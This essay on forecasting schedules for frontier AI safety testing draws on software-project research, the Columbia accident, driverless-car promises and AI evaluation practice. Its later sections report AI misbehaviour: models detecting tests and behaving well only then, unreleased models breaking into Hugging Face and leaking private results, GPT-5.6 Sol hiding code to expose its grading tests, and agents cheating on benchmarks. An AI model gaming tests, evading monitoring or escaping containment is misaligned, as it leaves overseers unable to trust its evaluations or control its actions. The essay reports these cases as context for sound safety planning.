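Choosing the reference class is the hardest problem, because a planner can get almost any forecast by selecting which past projects to include. With enough data, an algorithm can choose the class. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) describes one that used measured features of each firm to select 1,073 comparable observations for Amazon from 109,792 candidates. Forecasters of AI schedules don't have that much data, because there are far fewer frontier models.

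Even within a class, it isn't obvious how to compare a two-week delay on a small project with one on a large project. The usual method divides the delay by the project's planned duration. *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (2023) argues that nobody has justified this choice, and that the sum of all the planned task durations might serve instead. That sum can differ a lot from the project's planned duration when many tasks run in parallel, as they do in safety testing.

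### A reference class for frontier models

Reviewers should be wary if a developer claims that each frontier model is unique and therefore has no reference class. *Overspend?* (2013), a study of public-sector IT, found that projects whose own staff described them as unique were three times as likely to become black swans.

Fusion power has a similar problem, since planners have no fleet of finished plants to learn from. According to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), they assemble mixed reference classes from fission plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and major transport projects. A mixed class for frontier models might include large software projects, earlier model releases and driverless cars, whose developers have missed many of their announced dates. It would give a rough range at best, and forecasters would have to use their judgement to decide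 how much weight to give each group.

The developer's own rounds of safety testing are a better place to start because they involve the same organisation, tools and approval process. However, there are few of them and the tests keep changing. Recording each job separately (capability tests, red-teaming, retesting and so on) would provide more cases than recording one duration per model, and would show which job usually runs late. The general software figures can serve as a check. A plan that allows for no delay is more optimistic than every schedule average reported above.

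A laboratory's past durations can mislead a forecaster because they partly reflect how much time people were given. In the experiment by Buehler and colleagues, students with a one-week deadline finished a computer assignment in 4.3 days, while those with two weeks took 9.1 days on the same one. If testing always stops on launch day, the ratios of actual to planned time will all be 1.0. The forecaster has to treat any round of testing that still had required work left at launch as one that would have taken longer, by an unknown amount.

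To make useful forecasts, a laboratory would need to keep:

- the first estimate for each job, its date, and whether it was a target, an estimate or a commitment;
- any buffer included in that estimate;
- the list of required work at the time, with later additions marked;
- the actual start and finish of each job, including repeat tests;
- the work that was unfinished or dropped at launch;
- the same details for models that the company delayed, shelved or never released.

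The laboratory has to save a project's first estimate before anyone revises it. Otherwise each new plan overwrites the old one, and a project that slipped four times is recorded as having met its final date.

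## What time pressure does to testing and quality

Records of planned and actual dates show how late past projects ran, but not what people did to keep them from running later. A team facing a tight deadline can work faster, put in more hours or skip some of the work.

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviews 102 papers on the subject. Researchers mainly define time pressure either as a person's feeling that there is too little time for the task, or as how far a manager has cut the schedule below its nominal length (the compression ratio). A team can have one without the other, as the mistaken staff ratings in Yang and colleagues' study suggest.

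### Faster work, worse results

Kuutila and colleagues tallied the papers that had measured outcomes instead of asking for opinions. Seven found that time pressure made development more efficient, meaning that projects took less time or effort, or that people found more faults per hour. Two found that it helped efficiency up to a point and then hurt it, and two found that it reduced efficiency. Nine papers found that time pressure harmed quality, and three found that it improved quality.

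The tally counts each result by its direction, however weak the evidence. Two of the nine results that found harm had p-values of about 0.34 and 0.4, so chance could easily have produced them. Two of the three papers on the other side had even weaker evidence, with p-values above 0.9. I would trust the overall direction, but not the ratio of nine to three.

In one experiment in the review, Mäntylä and Itkonen had 130 students test a program by hand, some under a time limit. The rushed students found fewer faults each but more per hour. By pooling the work of several rushed testers, the researchers could get roughly the same number of faults for 59% less effort, or 71% more faults for the same effort, though someone then had to remove the duplicates. This supports running several short, independent attacks on an AI model instead of one long one, at least for faults that a person can find in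 a short session. Adding more people who each spend an hour won't uncover a fault that takes three weeks of elicitation to reach.

Time pressure doesn't speed up other tasks at all. In an experiment on writing database queries, a time limit didn't make people faster, and they got fewer queries right. The experimenters thought the participants had no good way to work faster. A case study at a telecom company attributed 40% of defects to time pressure. The share was 70% for inefficient or wrong algorithms and 17% for missing or wrong functions.

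These results seem to contradict the estimation models, in most of which compressing a schedule raises total effort. COCOMO II, for instance, adds 43% to the estimated effort when the schedule is cut by 25%. Kuutila and colleagues suggest that the time scale may explain part of the difference, because people can work faster for a while and then fix the resulting errors later, during maintenance.

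Skipped work probably explains some of the rest. In one simulation model based on interviews, developers under pressure skip code reviews, unit tests and documentation. A project that skips a month of testing records a month less effort, which looks like higher productivity. The 43% would then be the extra effort needed to do all the work in less time, and the apparent saving would come from leaving some of it out.

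### How much pressure is too much

Nan and Harter (2009), in *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time*, tested whether moderate pressure helps and heavy pressure hurts. They used project data from a large international technology firm and looked at calendar time and total effort, adjusting for the development process and the software's size, complexity and quality. The study covered 66 projects, according to a summary by Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, titled *Hva skjer når budsjett eller leveransedato presses?* ("What happens when the budget or delivery date is squeezed?"). The summary describes pressure as the amount by which the client had cut the budget or delivery time below what the project team thought realistic.

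As expected, the effect of budget pressure depended on the size of the cut. Cuts of up to about 10% were associated with less effort and faster delivery. Cuts between 10% and 25% brought no further gain. Beyond 25%, performance fell, and it fell more steeply as the cuts deepened. The resemblance to Meyer's limit on schedules is probably a coincidence, because this 25% threshold concerns budgets. Simula expects the thresholds to be lower for the most complicated tasks, which would presumably include a round of safety testing with new tests for a new model.

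Schedule pressure did not produce the predicted curve, and accounts of its effect differ. Simula reports no measurable effect on time or effort. Kuutila and colleagues interpret the same regressions as showing a linear relationship, with more schedule pressure associated with shorter projects and less effort. Nan and Harter suggested that the clients' involvement may have reduced the benefits of a tight deadline. Simula adds that managers offset the harm by bringing in more people, which Brooks's law warns against on late projects.

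In an earlier study, *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development*, Nan, Harter and Thomas (2003) did find the curve for schedules, though with some very odd numbers. They analysed projects from 1984 to 1994 and calculated that teams finished soonest when management cut the team's own estimate by 55%, and used the least effort when it cut the estimate by 74%. The cuts applied to the deadline, not the actual duration, so teams didn't necessarily finish in 45% of the estimated time. The figures are still a poor basis for planning, because the sample was small and the curve for effort appeared with one statistical method but not with another.

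Nan and colleagues also concluded that schedule pressure does not substantially affect quality, but they acknowledge that a small sample can hide a real effect. The larger body of work in the 2019 review suggests that schedule pressure does affect quality.

### Why testing absorbs the delay

Quality assurance (testing, reviewing and fixing defects) attracted 17 papers in the review, more than any other stage of development. Design and programming had five each, and requirements had two. These counts mostly show where researchers looked, but there is also reason to expect problems at this stage, because testing comes last, just before a fixed deadline, and every earlier delay leaves less time for it.

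Suppose that a plan allows 30 weeks for building a system and 10 for testing it, with a fixed launch in week 40. If building runs 10% late, the slip is three weeks and testing loses 30% of its time. If building runs 22% late, about the average schedule overrun in the older surveys, testing has 3.4 weeks left:

10 − (0.22 × 30) = 3.4

The compression ratio for testing is now 0.34, while the whole project's is still 1.0. A reviewer therefore has to calculate the testing ratio separately and recalculate it whenever an earlier stage slips. The same compression may partly explain why outside testers get so little time with some AI models.

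Hurried builders also make more mistakes, so the work left for testing may grow as the time for it shrinks. Ebert and Jones, whose work the review covers, point out that a team can't finish testing software that starts with too many defects, because the software doesn't work. The team then has to move the delivery date or lower the standard. Another study looked at eight failed projects, six of which had omitted quality assurance because of an over-aggressive delivery date. In a survey of 226 practitioners, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle to reviewing software, more than named any other obstacle.

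One large software company tried buffer periods. After several weeks of normal development, coding stopped, and managers left the time unallocated so that teams could deal with whatever had come up. Teams with these buffers kept to the schedule better and met their release dates. In the 40-week plan, a three-week buffer before testing would absorb all of the 10% slip and about half of the 22% slip.

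### Hidden shortcuts

*The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (Austin, 2001) examines shortcuts that managers can't see, unlike a cancelled test. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), a press release from the journal's publisher, describes Austin's example of a team installing software in a new factory. The team was running late and took a shortcut that it knew would eventually crash the system, but not until the team's role in the failure was less obvious. The team met its deadline, but the software failed a few months later, and the unplanned shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

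Austin modeled the problem as a game between a manager and developers whose work the manager cannot fully observe. Each developer cares about quality but also fears that missing a deadline would hurt their career. When a deadline turns out to be impossible to meet honestly, the developer can miss it openly or take a shortcut and appear to be on time.

Whether a developer takes a shortcut or misses the deadline depends on how unusual it is to be late. If most deadlines are easy to meet, a developer who misses one stands out, so the shortcut is tempting. If everyone regularly misses deadlines, being late carries little stigma and developers have less reason to hide it. Austin concludes from this that managers can eliminate shortcuts by setting more aggressive deadlines. Adding slack doesn't always protect quality, because it makes impossible deadlines rarer, and a developer who still gets one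 then stands out more for missing it.

Two later laboratory experiments supported the mechanism. Participants took fewer shortcuts when they believed unrealistic deadlines were always present, though such deadlines had to be more common than the theory predicted before shortcuts fell sharply.

According to INFORMS's summary, Austin advises managers to add time to developers' estimates when they plan, and to subtract time from them when they set deadlines for individual tasks. This fits McConnell's distinction between an estimate and a target, but it only works if missing the target has little consequence. Missing a company's announced launch date has much larger consequences, so Austin's model predicts that a safety team that has to finish by that date will take shortcuts. A reviewer may learn more by asking what happened to the last person who reported that a safety test would be late.

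### The Columbia accident

A fixed date can also affect which problems managers treat as urgent. On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which published its report that August, examined both the foam and NASA's schedule.

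NASA aimed to launch a connecting module on 19 February 2004 to complete the core of the International Space Station. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to that date. The board found that the schedule had no margin for unforeseen problems, and that flights were so close together that NASA could not be sure of dealing with a fault on one before launching the next.

Foam had struck another shuttle's booster rocket in October 2002. Managers did not classify the strike as an in-flight anomaly, a label that would have brought closer scrutiny. They asked for an investigation but set its due date after the next launch, and it was still unfinished when Columbia took off. While Columbia was in orbit, managers worried about how its own foam strike might affect the launch schedule, and they turned down engineers' efforts to get pictures of the wing.

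The board wrote that the countdown may have begun to influence managers' decisions, including those about the October strike. It listed schedule pressure among several organisational causes, including years of tight resources and the habit of treating the shuttle as a routine vehicle. Foam had also been coming off shuttles long before anyone set the 2004 date, and managers had grown used to it. The report therefore supports the claim that the date contributed to the accident, but not that Columbia would have survived without it. An AI schedule can repeat the problem with the October decision if it makes the answer to a safety question due after launch, when it can no longer affect the decision to launch.

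### When AI tools write the code

AI coding tools might relieve this time pressure, since faster building should leave more time for checking, but only if the checking can keep up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before the team merges it into the product.

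The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they adopted the tools with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that the tools multiplied output by 1.46, though some stricter methods gave smaller gains. Because the company did not limit spending on AI tools, He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound.

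The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, which roughly doubled the load on each reviewer.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests was also growing fast. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase.

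It is harder to say whether quality fell. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, which is a little generous, because the share of pull requests that were never merged rose from 9% to 15%. The share that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that nothing got worse, because the measures miss security holes, outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The revert rate also misses faults that nobody noticed, and fewer people were looking for them.

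The pressure also shows in waiting times. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes made by AI agents merged faster on average than those made by people. Some agents may get simpler tasks, and code also merges quickly when nobody reads it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most changes that people made with AI closed without explicit review.

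Some companies that build AI models seem to be reviewing code less thoroughly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes. The decline in both suggests that reviewers were short of time for all code, not just AI-assisted code.

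Faster coding does seem to move the time pressure to review, and a planner who ignores this will cut the wrong part of the schedule. If AI tools shorten the 30 weeks of building in the earlier example to 20, testing still takes 10 weeks. Cutting the whole plan by a third would remove more than three of those weeks without making testing any faster. He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity as carefully as coding capacity, and deciding in advance which changes may go in without a human reviewer.

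## Why learned systems carry different schedule risks

Almost every figure so far, from the 75% limit to the average delay of about a fifth, comes from software that people wrote. The developers of a frontier model choose the data, the training method and the amount of computing power, and must then find out what the model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that large training runs are experiments that sometimes surprise the people running them. A model's schedule carries all the risks of a software schedule, and some others.

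### Testing a model that is still changing

Testers of ordinary software can start on the finished parts while programmers write the rest. Training can change any of a model's weights, so no part of the model is finished until training stops. Before then, testers have only checkpoints, not the version the company will release.

Tests on a checkpoint are still worth running. If an early version can help someone break into a computer network, the final one very probably can too, and finding this out early gives the developer several weeks to prepare. A reassuring result is weaker evidence about the final model, because a model that fails a dangerous task may succeed after another month of training.

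Good behaviour can also disappear during training. Pachocki says a model's reasoning can seem well aligned after one stage, but if developers then train it hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to bend that reasoning to justify whatever achieves them. He thinks recent cybersecurity incidents with another company's model were probably examples of this.

Suppose a team completes eight weeks of tests on a checkpoint, and a late round of reinforcement learning then makes the model much better at coding. If half the results depend on coding ability, the team needs another four weeks to redo those tests. Safety testing goes from 100% complete to 50% complete, though nobody has worked slowly or made a mistake. It is unclear how often this happens at frontier companies, but planners who count checkpoint tests as finished are assuming that it won't.

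### Abilities that nobody specified

A software team knows which functions it will have to test because somebody asked for them, but a frontier developer can't fully list in advance what it will have to test. According to Pachocki, OpenAI puts a lot of effort into testable predictions, but current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. He adds that it is becoming harder to understand exactly how capable a model is, even once it exists.

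The amount of safety work depends on the answer. Suppose that a model which stays below every danger threshold needs 4 weeks of testing, while one that crosses a threshold needs 14, because the team also has to build safeguards and attack them. If the chance of crossing is 30%, the average is:

(0.7 × 4) + (0.3 × 14) = 7 weeks

The team needs four weeks in the first case and fourteen in the second, so a seven-week estimate fits neither. The planner would do better to publish two dates, along with the test result that determines which one applies.

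### Repairs that cause new faults

A programmer can often fix a fault by changing the few lines that cause it. A model has no such lines, so developers usually train it further, which can worsen behaviour that had already passed its tests.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied repairs of ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). They rejected any repair that significantly damaged general ability in knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. They also scored each repair on several benchmarks and gave it zero overall unless it improved results on every one.

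The study collected 30 repair ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, covering seven of the ten faults. For three of those seven, no idea both preserved general ability and improved the model on every benchmark. Participants had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, so the study measured first attempts, though that is what many plans allow for.

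If each round of retraining and retesting has a chance p of clearing every required test, the chance of success within n rounds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With two-week rounds and invented values for p, the dates are:

| Chance that a round succeeds | 70% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 1 in 3 | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |

The formula assumes that every round is equally likely to work. A team will do better than the formula predicts if it learns from its failures, and worse if only the hardest faults to fix remain.

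### No agreed end to testing

Testers can't try every input to an ordinary program or a learned system. They can at least compare an ordinary program's output with a specification, but they can't check a learned system's output that way against a requirement like "does not deceive people."

Testers can partly establish how rare a fault is by counting conversations without it. If a fault appears with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3 ÷ p. To be 95% confident that a fault occurs less than once in 10,000 conversations, testers need about 30,000 conversations without it. For one in a million, they need about 3 million. Automated tests can run that many, but the result applies only to the version tested, so strictly speaking, testers have to restart the count after retraining.

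The test conversations must also resemble real use. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that this is getting harder because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. A model that behaves well only when tested would pass all 3 million test conversations.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute call this kind of work "fuzzy", meaning that it lacks clear criteria for success. They point out that nobody can safely deploy a dangerous model to see whether it does harm. Testers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results predict how the model would behave once deployed.

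Combining the substitutes takes judgement too. If three tests each have a 20% chance of missing a problem, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8% if they are independent, but 20% if they share the same blind spot. A fourth test with the same blind spot would lengthen the schedule and give the developer almost no new information.

Jan Leike, then a head of alignment at OpenAI, described where this could lead in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an AI safety podcast interview. A company has a model that is probably safe, and delay is expensive. Some experts are still worried, so the company waits a week, then another, as they run more tests, get inconclusive results and ask for more time. Leike proposed getting much better at measuring alignment. Without such measurements, a planner can only decide in advance which tests count and who has the authority to stop, which settles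 the dispute but doesn't make the model safer.

Testing methods can also stop working from one model to the next. OpenAI has relied heavily on monitoring its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. Pachocki reports that this monitoring is becoming less dependable, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything out. A laboratory that uses its last round of testing to forecast how long the next will take will leave out the time needed to replace a method that has failed.

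### The four-year deadline for superalignment

Some safety tasks are research, and nobody knows how long they will take or whether they will succeed. The best-known attempt to put a date on one is OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), which set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within four years. OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement.

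Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, told AXRP that they chose four years because they wanted an ambitious goal that felt achievable, and a date early enough to be useful if AI advanced quickly. In McConnell's terms this was a target, based mainly on when the world might need the answer and only loosely on how long the work would take.

Leike then worked backwards from it:

- By mid-2025, the team would know which techniques could align an automated alignment researcher, an AI system able to do this research about as well as a person.
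- By mid-2026, it would have mostly finished building that system.
- By mid-2027, it would have used the system to solve the larger problem.

This left two years for all the open research questions, after which the remaining work was supposed to be overwhelmingly engineering.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when Leike and Sutskever resigned. About 25 people remained. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen sources who said that the team never received anything close to the promised share and that executives repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment, but Leike had complained publicly that his team sometimes struggled for computing power. One source said that nobody had ever defined the promise. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very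 little until the fourth, so no team could have built a dependable schedule on it.

The project ended more than a year before its first milestone, so it is poor evidence of whether four years was enough. It is better evidence that a research deadline depends on the resources behind it. Leike had said that the team would have to tell the public if it missed the goal, but OpenAI dissolved the team before the deadline.

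The problem remained open in September 2026. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that his company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to solve the problem. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that some researchers now think the field is most of the way to solving alignment. When experts disagree this much about how much work is left, the average of their predicted finishing dates means very little.

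The deadline is uncertain as well. Leike said the project could take longer if AI progress slowed, since the need would be less urgent, and that the plan would have to change if progress sped up. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, gives a range of several months to several years for the full automation of AI research. Safety research that has to be ready by then could have ten times as much time at the long end of that range as at the short end.

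OpenAI did meet another dated research goal. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible that the company would have an "intern-level" AI research assistant by September 2026. That month OpenAI announced that it had one, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The company set the goal and judged the result itself, so this is weaker evidence than an independent finding. But the contrast with superalignment is plausible because, as Bowkis and colleagues explain, researchers working on capabilities can usually measure progress after each experiment, while those working on alignment often can't. In a plan with both, the capability work is more likely to finish on time, and the safety work has to catch up.

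### Announced and actual dates for driverless cars

Driverless cars have the longest record of missed dates for a learned system that has to be safe. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has been giving dates for them since 2013. Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* lists several from 2017 and 2018, and Fortune (2025) cites his pledge of a million robotaxis in 2020.

| Announced | Promise | Due | Outcome |
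|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York without touching the controls | End of 2017 | Missed; in February 2018 Musk gave a new date within six months, and Tesla missed that too |
| April 2017 | Drivers able to sleep at the wheel | About 2019 | Missed |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | A small service began in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car |
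| October 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | 2025 | Missed; by November 2026 Tesla had unsupervised taxis in Texas, but those in the San Francisco area still had supervisors |
| June 2025 | A car that drives itself from the factory to a customer | 28 June 2025 | Met |

Tesla's 2019 promise allowed at most 20 months, and the Austin service began after 74. Even if that small, supervised service counts as delivery, the work took 3.7 times as long as planned. About 6% of late IT projects run that far over, according to the curve that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted to such projects.

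Musk's estimates of the time remaining hardly changed. In 2015 he said full autonomy was two or three years away, and every year from 2019 to 2023 he expected it, or something close to it, by the end of that year. The promise he kept was for a single 15-mile drive, and he made it only weeks beforehand.

A single successful drive is much easier to schedule than reliability. Musk said in 2017 that working 99.9% of the time was not enough, because nobody should sleep in a car that crashes once in a thousand trips. Tesla has acknowledged that full autonomy depends on showing, over billions of miles, that the system is far more reliable than human drivers. By October 2026 its robotaxis had driven 3.3 million miles without supervision. Supervised miles are also useful, but the supervisor prevents some of the accidents that would show how reliable the system is.

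Other carmakers besides Tesla have also been too optimistic about self-driving cars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a list of predictions that car executives have made since 2017, all putting self-driving cars a few years away. None had come true by 2024, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Even after a successful launch, a system may have to be withdrawn. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that the authorities ordered driverless taxis off the streets of San Francisco after they had blocked traffic, obstructed emergency services and injured bystanders.

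These were public announcements, which may have differed from the engineers' own plans. When Tesla investors sued over Musk's dates, the company's lawyers successfully argued that his statements were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism, and a judge dismissed the case in 2024. The record therefore can't provide an uplift for an internal test plan.

Self-driving cars mostly stayed off the road until they were safer. Carmakers need vehicles, permits and insurance, and a crash is hard to hide. But little stops a company from releasing a language model on the planned day, so an underestimate that would delay a car by five years could instead lead the company to release a badly tested model on schedule.

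### Harm before release

Testing frontier models can itself be dangerous, as it was when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A day before reporting that incident, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had got onto the internet and published benchmark results it had been told to keep private, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

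Developers accept some of this risk on purpose, because elicitation often calls for versions with fewer restrictions than customers will get. Gioino (2026) notes in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI intentionally left its safeguards off for the test that led to the break-in. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters that models inside laboratories have not necessarily had much safety testing.

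A team that tests a capable model first and adds protections just before launch is working in the wrong order. If the sealed test environment and monitoring take three weeks to build, and the plan schedules that work to start on the same day as the tests, the tests must either begin three weeks late or run without these protections.

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, goes further, arguing that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm" because a capable misaligned model will already do damage during training or internal tests, Axios reports. His organisation is in the business of testing models and would gain from earlier access, but the July incidents support his argument.

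He is right about harm that a model causes on its own initiative. Public release still matters a great deal for misuse, because it gives the model to many people, some of whom want to do harm. A schedule therefore needs one deadline for containment and another for safeguards against outside misuse. Delaying the launch by a month does not help with containment if staff keep using the model in the meantime.

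### What could make the work faster or more predictable

Some aspects of frontier development are predictable. Pachocki notes that OpenAI has seen consistent returns from more computing power since about 2017. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, tends to improve smoothly. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely ones. Before paying for a large training run, developers can often extrapolate the model's perplexity from smaller runs.

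OpenAI now regards perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for capability thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Perplexity could help planners decide before training whether to reserve the 4 weeks or the 14. They would still need the tests, because they can't tell from a single number whether a model can design a pathogen or deceive its users. OpenAI also proposes that the criteria for passing the first threshold focus on whether people can still monitor the model, which someone has to test separately.

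The stronger evidence for faster safety work comes from Chen and colleagues. They set AI agents to work on the same ten faults, in teams of five, for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a repair, trained the model for about half an hour and used the results to try again. Human researchers had tackled seven of the faults, and for all seven the best automated repair beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

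The comparison favors the agents, because they could revise their work and the people could not, and because each winning score was the best of roughly 150. But the repairs also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In an early trial on a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a similar agent used only about 2,400 training examples to bring the model's alignment scores on these ten faults close to the released version's. Given results like these, a planner could reasonably schedule shorter repair rounds for a fault that already has good tests.

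Repairing a fault requires tests for it, so if no benchmark exists yet, the plan should include time to build several good ones. Chen and colleagues gave the agents three to five validated benchmarks for each fault, and found that training against only one did not produce a repair that generalised. They also excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs for cheating, for example by building training data to imitate the benchmark.

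Bowkis and colleagues see a greater danger in work that lacks clear criteria for judging it. Developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. An automated programme could then appear to finish its safety work early by delivering a convincing assessment that is wrong, even if no agent intends to deceive anyone.

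People still do much of the judging. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning was a minimal share of the work researchers handed over.

Suppose a ten-week safety plan has six weeks of well-measured testing and repair, followed by four weeks of judgement. If agents do the testing and repair six times as fast, that part takes one week and the whole plan takes five. Even faster agents could save at most one more week. But an executive who hears that AI has made safety work six times as fast may expect the whole plan to take less than two weeks.

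## How long safety testing takes

System cards don't include how long a round of safety testing should have taken, so anyone checking a schedule has to estimate it from the time each task takes. Testers do the setup, elicit the model's capabilities, build new tests, run them, sometimes study people using the model, red-team it, analyse the results, and retest after each fix. Some of these tasks have documented durations. It also matters which ones a company can shorten by paying for more staff or computing power.

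### What fits into three weeks

Testers have to connect the model to their tools and find the prompts that bring out its full ability before they can get a useful result. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what external evaluators can do in different amounts of time. In one to three weeks, they can use public benchmarks, basic prompting and simple red-teaming to find obvious weaknesses and get a rough idea of what the model can do. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build custom software that lets the model work as an agent, or rerun tests that failed. With 20 working days or more, which the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations, they can do all of these things and repeat tests often enough to get statistically sound results.

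These limits come from published evaluation reports, earlier research and conversations with experts; nobody timed the jobs. The cutoff between short and long is the Code's figure. A team with its software ready could get much further in three weeks than one starting from nothing.

Charnock and colleagues also assume that the number of evaluators stays the same, so it's unclear whether doubling it would halve the time needed. It might for red-teaming, since several people can attack a model separately and pool what they find. Extra people help less with elicitation, where each attempt depends on the results of the last one.

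The drawback of a longer window is that the developer may keep changing the model during those 20 days. Charnock and colleagues warn that the version the evaluators tested may be too different from the released version. The developer can avoid this by freezing the model, which leaves less time for training, or by reserving several days at the end to repeat the most sensitive tests on the final version.

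Deeper access to a model can make up for some of the time that a short testing period takes away. Log-probabilities, for example, show how likely the model was to choose each word. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who sees only its answers may need thousands of attempts to measure that rate, while a tester with log-probabilities can get it from a single attempt. This works much less well for long tasks, which a model can complete in a huge number of ways. Testers also typically need more time to use deeper access, so a developer can't simply offer it in exchange for a shorter testing period.

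### When the old tests stop working

METR's measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how an existing test can fail to give an answer. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, a metric that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that typically take a human expert two hours.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

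| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not reported |

The top of the middle range is more than six years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which were already few. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more.

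METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded, based on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. A plan that allows time only to run an existing test leaves no time to find out that the test no longer works.

METR had rebuilt the task suite only five months earlier. It added 73 tasks, revised 53 and removed 15, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring was faulty or models could cheat easily (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The new version came about ten months after the original method, but that gap is a poor estimate of the labour involved, because METR was also doing other work and took the added tasks from an existing collection. METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described the new suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost everything in it.

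Much of the delay in building longer tests comes from timing people. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works out the cost of having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks:

2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours

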